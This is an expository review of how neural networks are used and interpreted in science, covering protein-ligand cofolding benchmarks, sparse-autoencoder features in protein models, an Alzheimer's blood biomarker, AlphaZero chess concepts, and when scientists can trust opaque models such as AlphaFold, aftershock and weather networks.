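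Changing the ligand gave mixed results. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose to block the bonds that hold it in its pocket. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose away. Another model, Chai-1, moved it out after the first methyl group, which they count as the right response. But in their own simulation, glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1 probably moved it too soon.

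A likely reason for these failures is that most of the models also use related proteins, found by a search, as input. CDK2 has almost 300 amino acids, so the search will probably find the same related proteins even after 11 of them are changed. Much of the input still describes a protein that binds ATP.

Later studies differ on how well these models work on new ligands. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 2,600 structures published after the models' training data ended. Accuracy fell steadily as the structures became less like those in the training data. The models usually found the right pocket but positioned the ligand wrongly inside it. Two more years of training data didn't seem to help a newer model with unfamiliar cases.

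By contrast, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, found that AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 correctly placed about 70% of 489 new ligands on a coronavirus protein, compared with 40% for a traditional method. Accuracy hardly depended on how similar a ligand was to those in the training data.

Kim and colleagues measured similarity by the ligands' chemical structures, while Škrinjar and colleagues measured it by how ligands sit in their pockets. Škrinjar and colleagues warn that chemically different ligands can sit in almost the same way, so a model may have been trained on a very similar arrangement even if the ligand is new. Up to 326 structures of ligands on the same coronavirus protein were already public, so its pocket wasn't new to the models either.

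Kim and colleagues also found that the models could place a ligand correctly but get the protein wrong. In 20 of the real structures, a loop of the protein had swung open, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these open loops. They conclude that the models have learned patterns in how ligands interact with proteins, rather than the deeper physics. Such patterns can be very useful for familiar pockets but misleading for unusual ones. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* gives the example of a cancer drug that binds in a less common pocket of its target. Every model put the drug in the familiar ATP pocket instead, about 16 ångströms from where it belongs. A prediction usually counts as correct only if it is within 2 ångströms.

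### What a model represents and what is true

Researchers need different experiments to find out what a model represents and whether that is true of the world. They can switch off an attention head in Geneformer to learn whether the model uses it, but they have to turn down a gene in a living cell to learn whether that gene controls another.

An interpretation can also be correct without revealing the law that scientists want. Liu and colleagues found that their long-memory network represented planets' orbits as ellipses. Planets do follow ellipses, but the ellipses don't give the force that acts on the planets. Co-expression is likewise a real property of cells, but finding it in a network trained on millions of cells doesn't make it regulation.

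Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, use the orbit and single-cell studies to argue that "interpretability research is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". They think the main problem is that models often don't learn the mechanisms behind their data, so better tools for reading the models wouldn't help. They propose building models around reusable mechanisms from the start, which a later section discusses.

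The evidence supports a narrower version of their argument. Liu and colleagues got a transformer to represent forces by making a few changes to its input and training, so a failure in one network may not extend to others of the same type. It is also difficult to show that a large network contains no trace of a law, because each test can detect only a particular thing in a particular form. But the orbit and single-cell studies show that a model's high accuracy is poor evidence that it has learned the underlying law. Scientists who examine an accurate model for a new law may find only a good set of shortcuts, even if they interpret the model correctly.

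## What have scientists learned by looking inside their models?

A network that hasn't learned a scientific law may still contain something its users don't know, such as which measurement indicates a disease. Researchers have looked for such knowledge in models of proteins, genomes and chess, and their results fall into three classes. Some are known facts that the model has recovered. Others fill in or correct database entries that can be settled with existing knowledge. The rarest are new claims that have passed an independent test, meaning one on people or measurements not used to produce the claim. An untested new claim is only a proposal and doesn't belong in any of these classes yet.

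### How biologists match features to annotations

Most of this work is on protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these networks learn to predict some of the amino acids in a chain from the others, much as BERT fills in missing words. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to split the networks' activations into features. People can't read a protein as they would a sentence, so researchers work out what the features mean by comparing them with databases such as UniProt, which record what the parts of known proteins do.

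Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, use a procedure that Elana Simon and James Zou developed for an earlier study called InterPLM:

1. Run the model on many proteins, record how active each feature is at each amino acid, and rescale the activity to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each pair of a feature and an annotation, try thresholds 0.1 apart, and count the feature as "on" wherever it exceeds the threshold.
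3. Score how well the places where the feature is on match the places with the annotation.
4. Pick the best feature for each annotation using one set of proteins, and report its score on another.

The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's "on" places that have the annotation) with recall (the share of annotated places where the feature is on):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

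Suppose a database marks 100 amino acids as binding zinc, and a feature is active on 80 amino acids, 60 of which are marked. The feature's precision is 0.75 (60/80), its recall is 0.6 (60/100), and its F1 is 0.67.

A feature can also get an F1 of 0.67 without containing any information. If half of all proteins have some property, a feature that is always on gets this score, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, therefore require a feature to beat the always-on score by at least 0.2. The threshold is about 0.87 for a property that half the proteins have, and about 0.38 for one that a tenth of them have.

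Another problem is that some features will match annotations by chance. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) compared the 16,384 features in an autoencoder's dictionary (its list of features) with 9,276 annotations, which makes about 152 million pairs. They label a feature only if it predicts an annotation on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size does.

### Recovering what was already known

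Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that InterPLM found thousands of features in the protein language model ESM-2 that match binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains. Etowah Adams and colleagues (2025) also trained autoencoders on protein language models and argued that the features could give insight into biological mechanisms. Evo 2's developers reported that their model, which was trained on genomes, has features for the boundaries between the parts of a gene and for viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in a program that had never seen a human game.

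All of these belong mainly in the first class, because the researchers identified the features by comparing them with what people had already described. These results are a useful check on the method. If autoencoders couldn't find binding sites that biologists know about, we would have little reason to trust them to find unknown ones.

The same kind of check works on models that predict structures. Migliorini and colleagues studied Boltz-2, which predicts the shape of a protein bound to another molecule. At one layer, features matched 29% of the annotations with an F1 of at least 0.5. One feature found the active sites of protein-cutting enzymes with an F1 of 0.93. The share of annotations matched depends heavily on how strictly researchers count, and it rose to 53% when a feature got credit for being on anywhere in the right complex of molecules.

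But a feature can match a concept well without giving control over it. Haque and colleagues studied a language model with 17 million parameters that writes antibody sequences. Features from an ordinary autoencoder clearly corresponded to particular regions of the antibody and to the genes it came from. When the researchers added features to the model's activations to get it to write antibodies from a chosen gene, however, a high correlation didn't guarantee control. A different kind of autoencoder, which learns its features in a fixed order of importance, gave better control, but its features were harder to interpret.

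Lu and colleagues' study of RumiFold has one of the more careful controls. RumiFold is an ordinary language model, Qwen3-8B, that they trained further to predict the shapes of proteins and then to answer questions about what the proteins do. Its input comes from ESM-C, a protein language model. They trained autoencoders on that input and on the activations that RumiFold stores for each amino acid while it predicts the shape.

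| Autoencoder trained on | Features labelled | Active-site annotations with their own feature (of 69) | Binding-site annotations with their own feature (of 141) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C input | 21.3% | 7 | 17 |
| RumiFold, before its final training on protein functions | 13.6% | 13 | 32 |
| RumiFold, after that training | 13.7% | 19 | 35 |
| Untrained dictionary | 1.1% | – | – |

The gap between 13.7% and 1.1% is good evidence that most of the labels aren't due to chance. It is weaker evidence of what RumiFold learned, because the input already had a larger share of labelled features. The increase in active sites from 7 to 19 is better evidence of what the model learned. The control randomizes only the autoencoder, so it doesn't rule out the problem Heap and colleagues found, that a random network also produces readable features.

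Lu and colleagues warn that their labels describe the features but don't establish what they cause, because they never removed or added individual features to see what would change. When they replaced the stored activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, RumiFold's answers were almost as accurate as before. The features together therefore carry most of the information the model uses, but the effect of each one is unknown.

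They did test the stored activations in other ways. They took 1,448 enzymes that RumiFold had correctly called catalytic and changed the amino acids that do the chemistry, along with their neighbours. The model stopped calling 32% of the enzymes catalytic, compared with 3% when they made the changes at random places. Putting back the original activations at the changed sites restored the catalytic label for 90% of the enzymes that had lost it. This is strong evidence that RumiFold uses what it stores at active sites, at least for some enzymes.

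One example looks at first like a discovery by a model. In 2023, biologists found that the human protein TMEM68 makes a type of fat and stops working if one amino acid, histidine 130, changes. Lu and colleagues kept TMEM68 and its close relatives out of most of RumiFold's training on protein functions, though the last stage included the cow version without its function. When the model predicted the function of TMEM68, it gave histidine 130 more attention than any of the other 323 amino acids. Erasing the stored activations at that position lowered the model's predicted probability that the protein is catalytic from 0.85 to 0.65, while erasing those at any of 24 other positions had no measurable effect.

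Lu and colleagues say this is not a discovery, because a biologist comparing TMEM68 with related enzymes would also have picked histidine 130. They also chose this protein specially, and across 369 other enzymes, attention identified the known active sites only about as well as a much simpler measure, how deeply each amino acid is buried in the protein.

Features can also help people design proteins, though so far the designs have mostly not been tested in the lab. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) started with measurements of only 24 variants of a protein, found the features that best predicted how well the variants worked, and strengthened those features to produce new designs. For most of the proteins, another trained network scored the designs, so nobody knows how well they would work.

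In one case, biologists had already measured every combination of changes at four positions, so real scores were available. The 50 designs made with features averaged 0.67, compared with 0.33 for random designs and at most 0.15 for designs made without the autoencoder. But the best random design scored 3.61, close to the 3.89 of the best design made with features. Since the measurements already existed, this result also belongs in the first class.

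### Filling gaps in databases

Suppose a feature activates at the same short motif in 50 proteins, and the database lists the motif for only 49 of them. The matching procedure counts the fiftieth activation as an error, but the database entry may be incomplete. A biologist can often check this against the sequence or another database. Simon and Zou reported that InterPLM's features could fill in missing annotations this way, so that part of their work belongs in the second class.

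Lu and colleagues did something similar without using features. For four enzymes with no active site listed in UniProt, they erased one amino acid at a time and looked for the one that most affected RumiFold's output. Each time, it was the one biologists would expect from how the enzyme's family works. In four of the paper's other eight case studies, however, the method picked out part of a nearby loop instead of the known active site. Someone using it to fill in a database would therefore have to check every suggestion.

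Some of their other cases are still proposals. UniProt lists two proteins as "probable inactive" enzymes, but both have the amino acids needed for catalysis, and RumiFold's prediction depends on them. If an experiment found that either enzyme works, UniProt would need correcting. RumiFold also predicts that a protein called DORIP1 cuts other proteins, which nobody has established or tested in a laboratory. The model included this function in its written answer, but its separate classifier gave it a low score.

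The largest published dictionary of this kind could in principle help with far more proteins. In January 2026, a team from EvolutionaryScale and Biohub released a version of ESM-C with 6 billion parameters and an autoencoder with 16,384 features. AI agents based on GPT-5 described every feature and assigned 3,096 to structural motifs, 2,984 to sites that bind other molecules and 1,189 to catalysis. The team also published the features' activity for 6.8 billion proteins, so other scientists can use the features without running the model.

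Hu and colleagues used these features to predict which of 161 classes an enzyme belongs to. Given only which 64 features were most active in an enzyme, a simple classifier was right 78.9% of the time. BLASTp, a standard tool that looks for the most similar known sequence, was right 80.5% of the time. When the classifier was also given how strongly those features were active, its accuracy rose to 85.6%. BLASTp found nothing similar for 123 of the 974 test enzymes. For those, the classifier's top five predictions included the right class 62.1% of the time. The method could help with proteins that resemble nothing in the databases, but the test covered only enzymes with known functions, so this result belongs in the first class.

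The same paper lists 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes and "await experimental characterization". Hu and colleagues found these candidates by searching existing database entries for words associated with enzymes, not by using the autoencoder's features. Nobody has confirmed the candidates by experiment.

### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The best candidate for new knowledge from a biological model concerns the length of the DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) describes Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA, including the methyl groups that cells attach to it. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from the fragments in a blood sample. The classifier's training data came from 81 people, about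 half of whom had a diagnosis.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) examines what the classifier relied on. The researchers expected patterns of methyl groups to matter most, because earlier research had linked these patterns to the disease. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and traced most of the classifier's performance to nine features, all strongly correlated with the length of the fragments. Cancer researchers already use fragment length, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

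The researchers then tested the idea without the network. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They repeatedly resampled the 81 people and kept the 11 measurements that were useful in at least 90% of the samples. They combined these in a simple weighted formula and tried it on 25 people from a separate group. For comparison, they built similar formulas from other kinds of measurement.

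| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methyl groups | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This result only just belongs in the third class. The claim was new, and it passed a test on people whose data hadn't been used to produce it. The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, so the signal probably isn't due to chance. But the intervals overlap so much that a test on 25 people can't show whether fragment length works better than methyl groups. The same team made the claim and ran the test, and Goodfire describes the work as an early proof of concept, with validation in larger groups still under way.

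Even if the result holds up, it may not reveal anything about the disease. Goodfire points out that fragment length could reflect real damage or something about how the samples were collected. The formula did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51). That could mean the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, or that the formula doesn't work on data from a different study, although it did work on the 25 people.

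Pleiades gave the researchers a reason to measure the length of DNA fragments before trying many other measurements. The concept wasn't new, since anyone can measure fragment length.

### Which concepts can people find?

Peng and colleagues recommend autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, and pointing to a measurement worth trying is a task of this kind. In such tasks the concept is the output, as when someone wants to know what makes people click on a headline, rather than an input, as when someone wants to detect mentions of dogs.

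They count a familiar concept as "unknown" if people don't know what it predicts. A researcher may understand surprise, for example, but not know that it predicts clicks. Fragment length was unknown to Alzheimer's researchers in the same way. The argument is convincing for this kind of discovery, but it doesn't show that autoencoders can give people concepts they have never had.

People can label only what they recognise. An autoencoder may list a feature that corresponds to something new, but a researcher still has to recognise what it is. Migliorini and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for the features that best predicted Boltz-2's estimates of how tightly two molecules bind. Most of the top ten were active on the small molecules rather than on the proteins. Databases have few annotations for the parts of such molecules, so the researchers couldn't name those features.

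Having an AI model write the labels doesn't solve this. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) point out in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* that such labels depend on what scientists have already published about the proteins. An AI model can also describe anything. GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features in the ESM-C dictionary. Lu and colleagues trained an autoencoder of the same size on another layer of ESM-C, and only 21.3% of its features passed their rule. Some of the other descriptions may be right about things the databases leave out, but that is hard to know without testing whether the descriptions predict where the features will be active.

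Another option is to describe features by protein shape instead of database labels. Setlur and colleagues measured the local shape of the protein's backbone around each amino acid, including how sharply it bends and twists, and tested whether shape could predict where a feature was active. In the last layer of a small version of ESM-2, shape did better than chance for 94% of features, compared with 57% for database labels of whole proteins. Doing better than chance is a weak test, and their description of shape also included some information about the amino acids. Still, shape could distinguish features that had the same database label, so those features differed in a way the label didn't capture. When the researchers removed features linked to a particular shape, the model's predictions about which parts of the protein touch changed in the expected direction.

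Describing what a network has learned by its shape still relies on terms that people chose, and some of what the network uses may not fit any such terms. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people don't have, or they may store the familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

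### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People might be able to learn a concept without having a name for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) using AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. They wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero has and people don't, instead of studying its knowledge only through human concepts.

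Researchers started from positions in which AlphaZero had considered two lines of play and clearly preferred one. They then searched for a direction in its activations that was stronger along the preferred line than along the rejected one. Each direction was a candidate concept that had to pass two tests. First, an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero had to learn it from example positions and then choose better moves in new ones. Second, it had to fit the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from human games, which suggested it was new to people.

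Four grandmasters then solved puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all. Nobody explained the concepts in words, so the players had to work them out from the positions and moves.

All four players did better in the last phase than in the first, by between 6 and 42 percentage points, but the number of puzzles was small. If each phase had a third of the puzzles, the smallest gain was one more right answer out of 16 and the largest was five more out of 12. All four players were taught, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved just by getting used to this kind of puzzle. The teaching also failed for one of the concepts.

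The experiment belongs in the third class, like the Alzheimer's result, and has similar weaknesses. The players had to apply the concepts in positions they hadn't studied, so memorizing AlphaZero's moves wouldn't have been enough. But only four players took part, and the researchers who found the concepts also ran the test.

The grandmasters' comments suggest that they could partly explain the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, but it is hard to judge how fully they understood them, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. A player can find the right move but give the wrong reason for it, or a reason that covers only some of the positions.

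The excerpt also notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be unhappy with methods they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues. AlphaZero plays so much better than people that its moves could serve as the right answers, but a protein model may be wrong, so a biologist who learned a new concept from one would still have to test it in the laboratory.

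## When can scientists rely on a network they cannot explain?

A biologist who tests a model's suggestion in the laboratory doesn't need to know how the model produced it. But scientists often use networks because testing would be too slow or too expensive, and then they need some other reason to believe the output.

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which people come up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. A mathematician's proof is just as sound if the idea for the theorem came from a dream. Duede argues that a network's opacity likewise doesn't matter if the network only suggests a hypothesis, because scientists will justify the hypothesis in some other way. But if the output is itself the finding, the reasons for it are inside the network, where nobody can evaluate them. High accuracy on held-out data gives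 some confidence, but Duede thinks that most disciplines require more.

### A theorem about knots

Duede's first example is a 2021 study of knots by Davies, Veličković and colleagues. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians describe it with numbers that stay the same however someone pulls the string around. Some of these numbers come from the geometry of the space around the knot, and others, including one called the signature, come from algebra. Mathematicians had imagined that the two kinds might be connected but had no good evidence.

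The researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric quantities. It was right for about 78% of held-out knots, compared with 25% by chance, so the signature was very probably related to those quantities. They then measured how strongly the network's error responded to small changes in each input. It responded most to three: the longitudinal translation, λ, and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, μ. Together these numbers describe the shape of a tube-like surface around the knot.

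The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = real part of (λ / μ)

With the made-up values λ = 20 and μ = 1 + 2i, for example, λ/μ is 4 − 8i and the slope is 4. Their first conjecture about how the slope relates to the signature was wrong, as they found by constructing unusual knots that violated it. They revised the conjecture and proved the new version:

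|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

Here c is a constant, the volume is the size of the space around the knot, and the injectivity radius measures how narrow that space is at its tightest. A knot with a slope of 4 should therefore have a signature near 2, within a margin that grows with the volume. Halving the injectivity radius makes the margin eight times as wide.

The network gave the wrong answer for 22% of the test knots, but the theorem holds for every knot that has this kind of geometry. If the network had misled the mathematicians, they would have lost some time, but they couldn't have proved a false theorem, because the proof doesn't rely on the network.

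Duede considers the objection that measuring each input's influence is already a way of interpreting the network. He replies that the measurement concerned only the inputs, whose meaning everyone knew, and that the researchers could have found the same three inputs more slowly by trying different combinations. They therefore didn't need to know what the hidden neurons represented.

### Did the aftershock study need its network?

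Duede's second example is less convincing. A large earthquake changes the stress in the surrounding rock, which triggers smaller earthquakes called aftershocks. In 2018, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks happen (*Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*). They divided the area around each earthquake into cells, and the network used the calculated change in stress in each cell to predict whether it would contain an aftershock. The network had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the usual criterion, Coulomb stress.

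The researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three simple measures of stress explained nearly all of the variation in its predictions. According to Duede, geophysicists hadn't thought these measures relevant, and they learned from the network how to improve their theory.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, repeated the work with the smallest network possible.

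| Model | Inputs | Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of DeVries and colleagues | 12 numbers describing the change in stress | 13,451 | 0.85 |
| One neuron | Total size of the stress changes | 2 | 0.85 |
| One neuron | Distance from the earthquake and how far the fault slipped | 3 | 0.86 |

The total in the second row is the sum of the absolute changes in six components of stress. DeVries and colleagues gave their network those six absolute values and the negative of each, so it could have got its score by doing little more than adding up half of its inputs.

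The last model is a short formula:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = 10.18 − 2.32·log₁₀(r) + 1.16·log₁₀(d)

Here r is the distance from the fault and d is the average slip, both in metres. The predicted probability of an aftershock drops below one half about 24 kilometres from a fault that slipped by 1 metre, and about 49 kilometres from one that slipped by 4 metres, so the distance doubles when the slip quadruples. None of the three models forecasts aftershocks precisely. Only 5.4% of the cells where they predicted aftershocks had any, partly because the training data contained equal numbers of cells with and without them.

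Mignan and Broccardo also point out that DeVries and several of the same colleagues had already ranked these measures of stress in 2017, without deep learning, and had found an AUROC of about 0.85, so the network didn't lead anyone to them. Meade, the study's senior author, published a reply in *Nature*. Responding to a different critic, DeVries and Meade said they had wanted "some insight into aftershock location patterns" and had got it, as Synced (2019) reported. The measures predict aftershocks better than the usual criterion did in that comparison, but the network added little to what the group already knew.

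Duede's general argument still holds, because the case for a measure of stress doesn't depend on how anyone found it. But the example shows that opacity can cause problems even when scientists use a network only for hints. *Forecasting aftershocks* (Mignan, 2019) says that six hidden layers made aftershocks look like a highly abstract pattern, although seismologists had long known that they mostly thin out with distance. Trying a simple model first would have shown this without anyone having to look inside the network.

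### When the network produces the finding itself

In both of Duede's examples, people used a hint from a network and did the rest themselves. A network can also write a whole proof, for example in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Lean rejects a proof if any step is invalid. People can therefore accept a proof written by a network without trusting the network or knowing anything about its weights. They still have to trust Lean and make sure that the statement it checked is the theorem they wanted.

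This doesn't fit Duede's division very well. All the reasons for believing the theorem are in the proof, where anyone can check them, yet the division implies that opacity should be a problem because the output is the finding. Whether scientists can rely on a result depends on whether people can check it without using the network that produced it, not on whether the network was used in discovery or in justification.

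A laboratory can provide such a check too, even when most of the outputs are wrong. Suppose only 10% of the proteins a network designs to bind a particular target actually do. Nobody should rely on an untested design. But if each design has an independent 10% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. The evidence that it binds comes from the laboratory, and the failures cost only the money spent testing them. Showing that the protein would make a good drug would take further tests.

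### Structures that nobody tests

AlphaFold's users mostly don't check its outputs this way. Experimenters had determined about 170,000 protein structures by 2020, and by 2024 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* describes how scientists take structures from the database and use them as they are. Drug designers, for example, generate molecules to fit a predicted structure and then test the best molecules, but not the structure. If a molecule binds, that is some evidence that the structure was right, at least near the binding site. If it doesn't, the structure may have been wrong, or the molecule may have been a bad one.

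Duede names protein folding as a case in which the output is the finding and opacity therefore matters. A theory called computational reliabilism gives a different answer. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed it for computer simulations, which Humphreys considered too long for any person to follow. They argue that people can justifiably trust a result if the process that produced it is reliable, even if they can't follow the process. They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

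1. Verification and validation, which means checking that the program calculates correctly and that its results match measurements.
2. Robustness analysis, which means checking that a result doesn't depend on one questionable assumption.
3. The method's history of successes and failures.
4. The knowledge of experts, who can recognise an implausible result.

People trust many instruments for similar reasons. Most biologists who use a microscope couldn't derive the optics, but they know it shows familiar things correctly and that other methods agree with it.

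A record of this kind supports only a particular error rate. If a network makes no mistakes in 300 independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The tests also have to resemble the cases in which people will use the network.

Researchers can test AlphaFold on structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published, and its accuracy on those is evidence of its accuracy on similar proteins that nobody has measured. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, so users can avoid the parts most likely to be wrong. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* therefore overstates the difficulty when it argues that computational reliabilism doesn't extend to AlphaFold's new structures because there are no measurements to validate them against and no theory of folding that experts could use to check them.

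The paper also argues that a good record doesn't amount to scientific knowledge of a particular case. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million can be almost sure of losing, but doesn't *know* that the ticket will lose. Likewise, knowing how often AlphaFold is right doesn't mean knowing that a particular structure is right, unless the prediction follows from an established principle. Because the paper still aims to count AlphaFold's structures as scientific knowledge, it concludes that AlphaFold may have learned a principle of folding, and that such a principle can belong to scientific knowledge even though no human has access to it.

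A scientist who is 95% sure of a predicted structure can plan experiments around it without settling whether that counts as knowledge. But the scientist needs to know whether the 95% applies to the protein being studied. AlphaFold 3's accuracy on natural proteins, for example, was a poor guide to its accuracy on the altered ones that Masters and colleagues tested.

### Filling the gaps in a picture of a black hole

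Astronomers face a similar problem with images of black holes. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world, and each pair of telescopes provides one sample of the image. There are so few pairs that many very different images fit the data, so researchers need extra assumptions, such as smoothness, to choose between them. They are also falling behind on analysis. They published their first image in 2019 from data collected in 2017, but didn't publish an image from the 2018 data until 2024. Neural networks could speed this up, but the collaboration hadn't used machine learning for its official images as of July 2026, according to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026).

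Doboszewski and Elder accept a version of computational reliabilism and set out when astronomers may trust an opaque method:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
3. They have tested the method on something that other methods have already explored.
4. Its results agree with those of independent methods.

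The first two conditions always apply. Together with the third, they are enough for routine work, such as watching a known black hole for changes at a resolution astronomers have already achieved. For anything new, such as sharper images, the method must also meet the fourth.

A search for asteroids met these conditions. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. Researchers trained a network on these trails and used it to search the whole archive. They then examined the 2,487 possible new trails it found and confirmed 1,701, or 68%. Nobody knows how the network recognises a trail, but this doesn't make the confirmed trails less certain.

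A network trained on too narrow a range of data can fail on data from another source. In one cosmology study, a network estimated how much matter a simulated universe contained, to within about 10%, from the properties of a single galaxy. But a network trained on galaxies from one simulation program failed on galaxies from another, and vice versa, presumably because the networks had learned something about the programs as well as about universes. Testing on held-out data from the same program would not have revealed the problem.

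A method called PRIMO produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 about twice as sharp as the official one. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated images how fine details usually go with coarse ones, and it uses those patterns to fill in detail the telescopes couldn't resolve. Doboszewski and Elder don't think anyone should rely on the extra detail, since no independent method can confirm it. Agreement with the official image would be only weak confirmation, because PRIMO's simulations assume a mass for the black hole that comes partly from that image. PRIMO's developers also published a version blurred to the telescopes' resolution.

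Understanding how a method works isn't enough to make its results reliable. PRIMO isn't a neural network, and researchers understand fairly well how it works, but its weak point is the simulations it learned from. For the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, no simulation met all 11 constraints from observations, and astronomers don't know whether the cause is the physics, the measurements or the numerical methods.

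### How a good record can mislead

Creel argues that scientists need transparency partly to detect artefacts, which are results that come from the method or the data and not from the thing under study. She would therefore say that even a method that looks reliable needs to be transparent. A good record doesn't rule out artefacts, because the same artefact can make a network look accurate in every test.

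Suppose one hospital supplies 500 chest X-rays of infected patients, all with a letter printed in the corner, and another supplies 500 X-rays of healthy people without the letter. A network that uses only the letter to classify the images will be right every time, including on held-out images from these two hospitals. At a third hospital that prints the letter on every X-ray, the network will classify every patient as infected. If 10% of that hospital's patients are infected, the network will be right 10% of the time.

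Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) built a network like those in dozens of published studies, then varied it slightly to allow for chance differences in training. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they audited hundreds of versions on thousands of X-rays. The networks performed worse on images from new sources. Using methods that show which parts of an image affect a network's answer, the researchers found that the networks relied on features unrelated to the disease, such as markings that hospitals add to the images.

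Few patients, if any, seem to have been harmed. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such networks was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. One of the faulty models had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for treatment or only for research.

The study supports only part of Creel's argument. The new images were enough to show that something was wrong, without anyone looking inside the networks. Looking inside showed what was wrong, which researchers needed to know to collect better data. It could also have revealed the problem before anyone had images from another source. New images only help if they lack the artefact. If the other hospital had also marked its infected patients' X-rays, the networks would have passed that test as well.

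### Storms stronger than any in training

The X-ray networks failed because they learned the wrong thing, but a network that has learned roughly the right thing can also fail when conditions go beyond those in its training data. Weather forecasters worry about this because the most dangerous storms are also the rarest.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a network that predicts the weather in six-hour steps. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. The full training data covered 1979 to 2015. In one version, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly corresponds to a cyclone of Category 3 or above.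 This removed a quarter of the data, so for comparison they made another version that dropped a random quarter but kept all the strong cyclones. Two more versions each left out strong cyclones from only one ocean region.

They trained five networks on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

| Left out of training | Accuracy on ordinary weather | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
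|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Good | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong cyclones | About the same | About the same |
| All strong tropical cyclones | About the same | Much too weak, with pressures barely below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in one region | About the same | Some success in that region |

In nearly all the forecasts of Hurricane Lee in 2023 from the first two versions, the storm's pressure fell below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong tropical cyclones had Lee weakening at first and then staying above 980 hPa. These networks predicted a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5 one, and nothing in their forecasts indicated that they were wrong.

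The random removal shows that the problem wasn't just a lack of data. The networks that failed were as good as the others at predicting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strong ones, so a good record on ordinary weather is little evidence that a network can predict extremes.

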